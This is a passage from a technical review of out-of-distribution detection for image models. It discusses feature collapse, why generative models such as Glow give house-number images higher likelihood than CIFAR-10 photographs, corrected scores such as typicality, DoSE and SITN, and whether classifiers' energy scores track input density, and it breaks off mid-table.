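The standard remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which keeps the distance between two inputs' features within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

K_L·d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ K_U·d(x₁, x₂).

Here x₁ and x₂ are separate inputs, not coordinates of one input. The lower bound stops different inputs from being mapped to the same features. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such constraints reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. Training the network to reconstruct its inputs did not prevent collapse.

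A constraint that keeps different images apart in feature space can't hold for all images if the network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 256 features, because no continuous map into fewer dimensions keeps every pair of points apart. The constraint also requires a measure of distance between images, so we still have to choose a representation.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the two-coordinate example. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to predict its class. The paper shows that the most compressed representation that still predicts the class contains no information about properties that all the training images share. Real training may not compress that far, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments don't measure how much of this information remains.

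Yang and colleagues ran experiments on eleven narrow datasets, such as satellite images and slides of colon tissue. They tested each network on held-out classes from the same dataset and on unrelated images, such as digits and ordinary photographs. The table gives the average FPR95 over ten of the datasets, leaving out one outlier. The first two scores use a network fine-tuned on the narrow dataset. The third measures the distance to the nearest training examples in the features of DINOv2, a network pre-trained on varied images.

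| Score | Held-out classes | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, from the logits | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Mahalanobis, from the features | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, from DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |

The energy score accepts far too many images that look nothing like the training data. For the network trained on colon tissue, it accepted 89.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The Mahalanobis score accepted only 8.7% of them, so the network's features must still hold some of the information that distinguishes photographs from tissue slides. Some of the apparent collapse therefore comes from the energy score not using that information.

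No representation in these tests was good by itself at detecting both unrelated images and held-out classes. The DINOv2 features nearly solve the detection of unrelated images but do worst on held-out classes. Using DINOv2 as a first filter and the fine-tuned network's nearest neighbours as a second reduced FPR95 on unrelated images to 2.5%, with 64.3% on held-out classes.

### How much of the error comes from the features

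Li and colleagues tried to separate information the features have lost from information the detector fails to use. They argue that a classifier trained only on ID classes is the wrong tool for OOD detection, because an unusual feature vector is not the same as an input from another distribution.

In one small example, a network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified them correctly 95% of the time. The OOD data were dogs, which the network had never needed to tell from cats. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

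Li and colleagues' main experiment uses two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. All four networks were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The OOD datasets are photographs of textures, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other ImageNet categories. For each combination of network and OOD dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on both ID and OOD features and tested it on new examples. They treat the oracle's errors as errors that no feature-based detector could remove.

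On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images. The error, measured as one minus the oracle's AUROC, fell slowly as models grew, and on ImageNet-OOD it was still over 5% for the largest model, a version of DINOv2. Calling this error "irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is limited to linear boundaries in feature space and a more flexible classifier might find differences that it misses.

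In a second test, Li and colleagues looked at information that the features contain but the detector doesn't use. They found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, kept between 32 and 256 of them, and chose the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. However, the best directions for one OOD dataset worked poorly for others. Keeping the 32 directions fitted to ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made textures and iNaturalist harder to detect.

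The gap to the oracle comes partly from not knowing what the OOD data will be. In the earlier example with OOD data centred at either 3 or −3, not knowing this lowered AUROC by at least 1.6 points on average. This loss affects every ID-only detector, so the gap alone doesn't show that classifiers' features are bad for estimating density. The cats and dogs example is stronger evidence, because there the overlap is in the features themselves.

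An oracle can also look much better than a detector because the test is faulty. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced a detector's AUROC of 32.6% on a document benchmark to such a fault. The supposedly OOD class, memos, was among the training classes and in the sample used to fit the detector. A classifier with access to the labels still separated the memos perfectly. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the same detector reached 91.1%.

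This fault does not explain Li and colleagues' results on ImageNet-OOD, whose classes lie outside the 1,000 used for training. Balachandran calls the two papers complementary and found a similar gap in 19 correctly built tests. In those tests, the detectors used a summary of how a network responds when parts of it are switched off. Classifiers trained with OOD labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100% using this summary, and no detector fitted to ID data alone matched them.

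Li and colleagues also found that a worse density estimate can be better at detecting OOD inputs. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet network, with a shared covariance matrix that describes how the features vary together. As they gradually moved this matrix towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the fit to ID data steadily worsened and the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD steadily rose. The fitted covariance cancels out the scale that the network gives each direction in feature space, which may remove information about unfamiliar inputs that the identity matrix preserves.

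## Likelihoods from generative models of images

A density over pixels does not depend on which information a classifier's features retain. Generative models can fit such a density to tens of thousands of images, and several researchers proposed using them to screen a classifier's inputs. In 2018, however, experiments showed that popular generative models give some unfamiliar images a much higher density than they give their training images.

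### How a generative model assigns a density

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, puts the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The density of the image is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1}).

A normalising flow, such as Glow, learns an invertible map f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same length. The model assumes that z has a standard normal distribution, and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the image:

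log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the latent term. The second is the volume term, which measures how much f stretches space around x.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes an image by a short code z and learns a distribution p(x | z) over the images that each code could produce. The density of an image is an average over all possible codes, which is too expensive to compute, so VAEs use a lower bound:

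log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here p(z) is a fixed distribution over codes, q(z | x) is a network's estimate of which codes fit the image, and the expectation is over codes drawn from q(z | x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[log q(x) − log p(x)], which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Training maximises the average log-density of the training images, or a lower bound on it. Papers usually report the negative of this value in bits per dimension, so a lower figure means a higher density. The figure is also roughly the number of bits per value that a code built from the model would need to store an image, compared with 8 bits for an uncompressed image.

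### The reversal

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on several datasets and measured the density it assigned to test images from the same dataset and from others. Besides CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), which both contain greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels.

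| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers take 1.075 fewer bits per value than photographs, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image over 3,072 values. A typical house number therefore has a density about 2^3300, or 10^994, times that of a typical photograph. For the flow trained on clothing, digits take 1.125 fewer bits per value over 784 values, so a typical digit has a density about 10^265 times that of a typical clothing image.

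Nearly the whole SVHN distribution shifts towards higher density, so a few odd images do not account for the result. PixelCNN and a VAE gave the same pattern, as did Glow models trained on ImageNet or on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Averaging five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. SVHN images also had the higher density throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

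The reversal only goes one way, since a flow trained on SVHN gives photographs a lower density than house numbers, as it should. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 6.4% for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD data, and 99.0% with the two datasets swapped.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused the reversal. House numbers had slightly lower latent terms than photographs but much higher volume terms, so their density was higher overall. To test this explanation, they trained a version of Glow whose map stretches space by the same factor everywhere, which makes the volume term equal for all images. House numbers still had the higher density. The volume term therefore produces the reversal in ordinary Glow, but the reversal can also occur when that term is the same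 for every image.

### Simple images have high density

The constant-volume flow is simple enough to analyse. If two datasets have the same mean, a second-order approximation gives the difference between their average log-densities as

E_OOD[log p] − E_ID[log p] ≈ ½ · Tr[∇² log p · (Σ_OOD − Σ_ID)],

where ∇² log p is the matrix of second derivatives at the mean and Σ is a covariance matrix. In the constant-volume flow, this reduces to a weighted sum of how much less the OOD data vary in each colour channel, and the weights are never negative. SVHN varies less than CIFAR-10 in all three channels (49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2 and 53.6 against 68.1), so the approximation predicts a reversal whatever weights the flow learns.

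Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. The narrow spike in the earlier one-dimensional example sits inside the ID data in the same way. To check this, they reduced the variance of both datasets by moving the pixel values towards mid-grey, and the density of both rose. Their analysis relies on a crude approximation and does not cover ordinary Glow.

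Images of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 flow. In 2019 Joan Serrà and colleagues found that images that compress to small PNG files tend to have high density. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, found the same strong relationship within CIFAR-10, using a newer kind of flow. This makes sense if high density means that an image takes few bits to store, since almost any reasonable image code can store a plain picture in few bits, even a code designed for different pictures.

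### Entropy and the size of the handicap

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, make the idea of simplicity precise with entropy, H(Q) = −E_Q[log q(x)], which is low for concentrated distributions. Let P be the ID distribution, Q the OOD distribution and p_θ the density from a model P_θ. The average log-density of OOD data under the model is then −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q). Subtracting the same expression for ID data gives

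E_Q[log p_θ] − E_P[log p_θ] = [H(P) − H(Q)] − [KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − KL(P ‖ P_θ)].

OOD data have a higher average log-density when the entropy difference exceeds the difference in KL divergence. This can happen even with a perfect model. For the narrow spike, the entropy difference is 3.32 bits and the KL divergence is 2.61 bits, so the average log-density of OOD points is 0.71 bits higher.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure these terms for images, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but the table above allows a rough estimate. If the flows fitted their own training distributions perfectly, the entropy would be 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.057 for SVHN, a difference of 1.407. The KL divergence of SVHN from the CIFAR-10 flow would be 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.332, and subtracting it from 1.407 gives the observed gap of 1.075. The KL divergence would have to be more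 than four times as large for SVHN to have the lower average density.

A difference in averages guarantees that most pairs of images are in the wrong order only if it is large relative to the spread of the log-densities. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that if the average gap is μ and the variances of the two sets of log-densities sum to σ², the AUROC is at most σ²/μ². With a gap of 3σ, for example, the AUROC is at most about 11%.

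The decomposition holds exactly for any model and any pair of datasets for which its terms are finite. It explains why simple OOD data have a likelihood advantage, but not why the KL divergence is too small to offset it.

### High density but almost no probability

In high dimensions, samples may hardly ever fall near the points of highest density. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, yet nearly all draws lie between 53 and 58 units away, close to √3072 ≈ 55.4. The density at the centre is about 2^2216 times that at a typical draw, but the shell at that distance has so much more volume than the region near the centre that it contains practically all the probability. Information theorists call such a region the typical set.

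Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that house numbers are like the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian, with high density but outside the typical set. The figures for Glow fit this. A distribution over d dimensions with an entropy of h bits per dimension has most of its probability in a region with a volume of about 2^(hd). For SVHN, that volume is at most about 2^(2.057d), and the CIFAR-10 flow's density there is about 2^(−2.389d). With d = 3072, the flow's probability of generating an image in that region is the product of the two, at most about 2^(−0.332 × 3072), or 10^−307. The flow would practically never generate a house number, although it assigns house numbers a far higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs.

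### Is the density estimate wrong?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to estimation error. They assume that the relevant OOD data lie outside the support of the ID data, so a model of CIFAR-10 that gives images of house numbers any positive density is wrong. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of this argument. With separate supports and a perfect model, the KL divergence would be infinite, but experiments do not show this.

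*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates estimation error by fitting a single Gaussian to data that rarely fall near 0. The best fit has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the fitted density is highest where data are rare.

Both sides of this dispute can be right about images. By the rough calculation above, the error is a misplaced probability of about 10^−307. Correcting it would leave the likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs practically unchanged, so the training objective barely penalizes a flow for it. A model can therefore fit the ID data very well and still be useless for detection. This is consistent with *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), which concludes that failures of likelihood tests are not clear evidence of a badly calibrated model.

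The error seems to be systematic. Random errors should differ between training runs and shrink when several models are averaged, but the five averaged Glow models gave the same reversal. The WAIC score takes the mean log-density across an ensemble and subtracts the variance, so it should penalise images on which the models disagree. But Morningstar and colleagues got an AUROC of only 14.3% with it on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

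### What flows learn from images

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain the systematic error by the architecture. Flows such as Glow and RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into a part that it copies and a part that it changes:

x_change → (x_change + t(x_copy)) · exp(s(x_copy)).

Neural networks compute the shift t and the scale s from the copied part. The layer adds the values of s to the volume term, so a large s raises the density. But a large s also magnifies what remains after the shift, which lowers the latent term. The density is therefore high when −t predicts the changed pixels accurately, so little remains to be magnified.

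With the usual checkerboard split, the layer predicts each changed pixel from its neighbours, which is easy in any image with smooth patches, whatever the image shows. A flow trained only on images of clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well.

Kirichenko and colleagues then split images into top and bottom halves, where neighbouring pixels should help much less with prediction. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, but the second and third layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and the second layer used it. Narrowing the networks that compute s and t improved detection. Flows could also separate two datasets when trained directly to do so, which means that they have the capacity but ordinary training does not use it.

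This explanation seems right for coupling flows, but it can't be complete, because PixelCNN has the same problem and has no coupling layers. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) converted images into 1,024 approximately independent components and fitted a flow built from ordinary fully connected networks. This removes most of the advantage of predicting a pixel from its neighbours, yet the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was still only 23.1%.

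The choice of model can matter greatly, even on the same data. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports an AUROC of 16.5% for a VAE's likelihood, while Morningstar and colleagues got 93.1% with a different VAE. The datasets' entropies are the same in both studies, so entropy alone can't explain the difference.

### Why the reversal is rare in tabular data

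If entropy and dimension explain why likelihoods do poorly on images, likelihoods should do better on tabular data, which has fewer columns than images have pixels. Kim and colleagues compared a simple flow with 13 other anomaly detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 85.8%. Its AUROC fell below 50% only on the yeast dataset, where it scored 46.5% and eight of the other detectors also scored below 50%.

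The study counts a reversal only if most other detectors beat the flow and each of those does so by at least a set margin. No dataset met this standard at the margins the study first tried, which started at 30 points. The test is lenient towards the flow, because a single detector that beats it only slightly is enough to rule out a reversal. However, no detector beat the flow by more than 16.6 points on any dataset, so a stricter test would also find few failures. The study chose every detector's settings by their average AUROC on these same datasets, so all the averages are probably somewhat too high.

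One of the two reasons Kim and colleagues give for the flow's success is low dimension. If each dimension adds a similar amount to the entropy gap, the gap in average log-density grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. When they kept only 30 of the 1,024 image components, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN rose from 8.4% to 34.9%. With the datasets swapped, it fell from 99.3% to 86.2%, as one would expect if adding dimensions widens the gap regardless of which dataset has the higher average log-density.

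Their other reason is that the columns of tabular data are weakly correlated. They estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 11 independent ways, which is 0.4% of the 3,072 values in each image. For four tabular datasets they list, the share is between 39% and 81%.

Low dimension alone doesn't prevent a reversal, since the narrow spike produces one in a single dimension. Perhaps anomalies in these tables are also rarely packed more tightly than the normal rows. Morningstar and colleagues suggest that low dimension may have helped Bishop's 1994 density test, which used 16-dimensional feature vectors.

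### Likelihood ratios and complexity

Some of the corrected scores compare the model's density with a second density that captures what images have in common. Ren, Liu and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019):

S(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_bg(x).

The background model p_bg is trained on copies of the training images in which each pixel is replaced, with a small probability, by a random value. This destroys some of the content but leaves general statistics such as the background colour. The method takes about twice as long as using a single generative model.

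Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the OOD data cancels when this score is averaged over the OOD distribution Q, leaving KL(Q ‖ P_bg) − KL(Q ‖ P_θ). For the score to work, the background model should fit the OOD data at least about as well as it fits the ID data. Because this is an assumption about the OOD data, the method again needs outside knowledge.

Results with likelihood ratios vary widely. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the frequency-regularisation paper reports that the ratio raised a VAE's AUROC from 16.5% to 86.4%. Morningstar and colleagues found no improvement for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the AUROC stayed at 6.4%. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, got 85.1% on that pair using a likelihood ratio with ResFlow, another flow. But with MNIST as the training data and Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data, the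 ratio reduced the AUROC from 97.9% to 8.7%.

Serrà and colleagues use an image compressor instead of a second model. As Bomatter and colleagues implement it, the score is

S(x) = log₂ p_θ(x)/d + c(x),

where c(x) is the size of the PNG file in bits per dimension. Suppose a plain image takes 2.4 bits under the flow and 3 bits as a PNG, while a detailed one takes 3.5 and 5. Their scores are 0.6 and 1.5, so the detailed image ranks higher despite its lower density. The score is effectively another likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the background model.

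Bomatter and colleagues found that this correction raised AUROC from 10.5% to 78.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With CelebA as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, it lowered AUROC from 17.9% to 7.7%, whereas Kim and Yoon got 80.0% on the same pair. The correction can also worsen a score that already works. In the frequency-regularisation paper, the likelihood from a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST detected noise perfectly, but the corrected score had an AUROC of 49.0%.

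### Typicality and the density of states

A typicality test rejects densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a single image, the score is

S(x) = −|log p_θ(x) + H|,

where H is usually the average of −log p_θ over the training images. The original test averages log p_θ over a batch of inputs, which makes small shifts easier to notice. Kirichenko and colleagues object that a real batch will rarely be entirely ID or entirely OOD. Some newer work still tests batches. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare a batch with the model using many likelihoods from inside a model built of sums and products, as well as its final output.

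The single-image test does much better than plain likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with an AUROC of 87.0% in Morningstar and colleagues' experiments. But it can't detect OOD data whose likelihoods resemble those of ID data. In the 3,072-dimensional normal distribution, a vector of ones lies √3072 from the centre, so its log-density is exactly the average. It therefore gets the best possible typicality score, though it looks nothing like random noise. The test also rejects some ordinary ID images. Bomatter and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 images it ranked as most unusual had plain backgrounds and very high likelihoods. Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density scores applies to this test too.

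Density of states estimation (DoSE), the method of Morningstar and colleagues, applies the idea of typicality to several statistics at once. For Glow, these are the log-likelihood, the latent term and the log of the volume factor. One version of DoSE estimates a one-dimensional density for each statistic from its values on the training images and adds up the logarithms:

S(x) = Σ_j log q_j(T_j(x)),

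where T_j is a statistic and q_j its estimated density. Using the parts separately helps because two images can have the same log-likelihood for different reasons. With CelebA as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the log-likelihoods overlap and the typicality test gets an AUROC of 63.4%. The latent and volume terms separate the datasets better, and DoSE gets 86.1%.

The table compares AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Morningstar and colleagues used Glow, Kim and Yoon used ResFlow, and Bomatter and colleagues used a continuous flow. A dash means the study did not report the score.

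| Score | Glow | ResFlow | Continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.4% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6.4% | 85.1% | – |
| Complexity correction | – | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Typicality | 87.0% | 88.7% | 79.0% |
| DoSE | 97.3% | – | 80.2% |

Typicality improves detection most consistently on this pair, while DoSE has the best single result but does much worse with the continuous flow. DoSE's results differ more on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, at 97.6% with Glow and 43.2% with the continuous flow. Image preparation may explain part of the difference. Bomatter and colleagues shrink the larger images, because enlarging the smaller ones leaves a blur that makes detection trivial. They cite another detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 99.9% to 50.2% when its developers made the same change.

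None of the scores that Morningstar and colleagues tested reliably separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The best AUROC was 57.1%, from a version of DoSE that uses a support vector machine.

Another way to look for typical points is to measure how steeply the log-density changes around an image. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes a score based on the length of the gradient of log p_θ with respect to the image. In the normal example, this length is zero at the centre and about 55 on the shell. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that the gradient is also small at an isolated minor peak far from the ID data. Heavy noise merges such peaks with the main body of data, so they measure the gradient's length at ten levels of added noise and fit a density to the ten lengths. With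 SVHN as the training data, this gave an AUROC of 100% against two datasets of ordinary scenes and objects. Plain likelihood already does well in that direction, but they also report good separation of CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

### Adding noise before scoring

If house-number images (SVHN) get a high density because their entropy is low, adding random noise should lower their density. Kim and Yoon left the score unchanged and added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only. Glow's AUROC rose to nearly 100% once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

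The earlier figures for Glow predict about this amount. Noise with a standard deviation of σ grey levels has an entropy of log₂(4.13σ) bits per value. The noisy images have at least that much entropy, so no model can encode them in fewer bits on average. Photographs take 3.464 bits per value, so noisy house numbers must take more once σ exceeds 2.7 grey levels, or about 0.01 of the full range.

A real detector has no labels showing which images are OOD, so Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, compares each image with the training images using the features of a network trained on ImageNet. If the highest cosine similarity is λ, SPEM adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4(1 − λ) to the image and then computes the likelihood. The standard deviation is 0.04 for an image with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.16 for one with a similarity of 0.6.

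SPEM has an AUROC of 99.2% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but the similarity λ alone has 99.5%. A variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise gets 99.4%. In that variant, the flow only measures how strong the noise is, and the detection comes entirely from the pretrained features. Kim and Yoon present the result as evidence that entropy governs the ordering of likelihoods, and do not claim that SPEM beats similarity.

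When tested with artificial similarity values that had an AUROC of only about 76%, SPEM got between 78% and 82% on three pairs with SVHN as the training data, so the flow improved somewhat on the weak similarity. But plain likelihood gets over 99% on all three pairs, so adding the noisy similarity made an almost perfect score much worse.

### Testing the latent vector

The vector of ones in the typicality example has an ordinary log-density but is not random noise. Bomatter and colleagues' method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), checks whether an image's latent vector looks like random noise. A continuous flow gradually turns noise into images, and running it backwards turns an image into a latent vector z. If the flow is accurate, the 3,072 entries of an ID image's vector behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so a single image provides a large enough sample for a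 statistical test.

The Anderson–Darling statistic checks whether the entries have a normal distribution. With the entries sorted from smallest, z₍₁₎, to largest, z₍d₎, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal value is below z, it is

A = −d − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/d) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍d+1−i₎))].

A large value means a poor match. A separate statistic tests whether the entries of z are independent. To compute it, SITN splits z into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean. The ratio is about 1 for pure noise and higher if z contains a regular pattern. For the vector of ones, all the power is at one frequency and the ratio is about 55. SITN converts both statistics to percentiles among ID images and rejects an image if the larger percentile is too high.

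SITN gets an AUROC of 94.6% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 80.2% for DoSE on the same flow. It gets 98.6% against SVHN when CelebA is the training data. Across 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images, such as blur and snow, it averages 85%, compared with 78% for DoSE and 59% for likelihood. CIFAR-10 against CelebA remains difficult, with an AUROC of 67.1%.

A perfect flow guarantees only that ID images as a group give normally distributed latent vectors. A single OOD image can still get an ordinary vector, as Le Lan and Dinh show by swapping an inlier and an outlier. SITN probably works because real flows leave traces of the image in the latent vector z. Kirichenko and colleagues had already noticed in 2020 that they could see the outlines of OOD digits in the latent vectors of a flow trained on clothing.

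Large patches of plain background also remain visible in the latent vectors of some ID images from CIFAR-10, so SITN wrongly rejects some of these images.

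## The energy score and the density of inputs

A density over pixels requires a generative model trained for the purpose, and that model may still rank house numbers above photographs. In 2020 Liu and colleagues proposed reading a density from a network that most users already have, an ordinary classifier. Their energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits:

S(x) = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)).

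The energy score needs no retraining, and it outperformed the top softmax probability in most of the tests in "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection". The paper also describes the score as "theoretically aligned" with the density of the inputs. That claim does not hold for a network trained only to classify, so the good results need another explanation.

### From logits to a density

An energy-based model assigns each input a number E(x), its energy, which should be low for likely inputs. The Gibbs distribution, which comes from statistical physics, turns energies into a density:

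p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z.

Z is the normalising constant, the integral of exp(−E(x)/T) over all inputs. T is a temperature, which Liu and colleagues leave at 1. Any positive density fits the formula with E(x) = −log p(x), so the formula assumes almost nothing until a particular energy is chosen.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had already made that choice for classifiers. They set the energy of an image x together with a label y to −f_y(x), which gives the joint density

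p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

Summing over the labels gives p(x) = Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z, and therefore

log p(x) = S(x) − log Z.

Z is the same for every input, so S would rank inputs exactly as the density does, without the need to compute Z. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) still derive the score this way in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the softmax formula, so the classifier's usual probabilities are consistent with this joint density, but they are also consistent with many others.

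### What the top softmax probability leaves out

Logits of 8, 1 and 0 have an energy score of 8.0, and logits of 2, −5 and −6 have one of 2.0, although their softmax probabilities are identical. In general, the logarithm of the top softmax probability is

log max p(y | x) = f_max(x) − S(x),

where f_max is the largest logit. With K classes, S always lies between f_max and f_max + log K, as *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) notes. For ten classes, log K is 2.3. The energy score therefore stays close to the largest logit, while the softmax confidence records only the small gap between the two.

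If S followed the log-density, the top softmax probability would be exp(f_max) divided by a multiple of the density. A higher density would then lower that probability unless the largest logit rose as much as the log-density. Liu and colleagues call softmax confidence a biased score for this reason. The log of the top softmax probability is the largest logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be high on ID data, so the subtraction cancels most of the difference between ID and OOD data.

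"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compares a CIFAR-10 photograph with an SVHN house number. Their softmax confidences are nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. If these scores are read as log-densities, the photograph has about 59 times the density of the house number. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave a typical house number about 10^994 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, so at least one of the two is badly wrong as a density over pixels.

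### Results without retraining

Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on a WideResNet, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Their OOD data were SVHN, photographs of textures, and four sets of scene images.

| OOD data | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
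| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

Average FPR95 falls by 18 points, but average AUROC rises by only 1 point, and AUROC falls on textures and SVHN. On textures, the energy score accepts fewer images than softmax at the 95% threshold but more on average across all ID acceptance rates, so it must do worse at some stricter thresholds. Some textures evidently get higher energy scores than much of CIFAR-10.

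The gain is smaller with CIFAR-100 as the training data, where average FPR95 falls from 80.41% to 73.60%. About three-quarters of that comes from the cropped LSUN images, on which it falls from 66.54% to 35.32%. On the other five datasets the average only moves from 83.2% to 81.3%, and on SVHN the energy score is slightly worse than softmax. (Liu and colleagues also fine-tune networks on outlier images, with much better results, but that is a different method.)

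### The shift that training ignores

Suppose we add the same number c(x) to every logit, where c can be any function of the input x. The softmax divides out the common factor exp(c(x)), so the class probabilities stay the same, and so does the training loss, which depends only on those probabilities. But the energy score becomes S(x) + c(x).

For example, choosing c(x) = −2S(x) turns the score into −S(x). The new network would have the same accuracy and the same loss on every image, but its energy score would rank all inputs in reverse, so an AUROC of 91% would become 9%. With other choices of c, the score could equal any function, including the true log-density. A low classification loss therefore gives no evidence about which function the network has learned.

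Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out this freedom when they introduced the joint density. They used it by training their model, JEM, to give the training images a high p(x) as well as the right labels. Liu and colleagues dropped that part of the training, which is slow and unstable, but still interpreted p(x) as a density of inputs.

### A counterexample on the number line

Morteza and Li construct a case in which the class probabilities are exactly right and the energy score is not aligned with the density. It works with their toy data, the two normal classes centred at −2 and 2. The logarithms of the two class densities are, up to a constant,

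−½(x ∓ 2)² = −½x² ± 2x − 2.

The term −½x² is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the softmax. Logits of 2x − 2 and −2x − 2 therefore give the correct class probabilities. With these logits, the energy score is log(exp(2x − 2) + exp(−2x − 2)).

| x | True density | Top softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.9997 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 1.0000 | 8.0 |
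| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.0000 | 18.0 |

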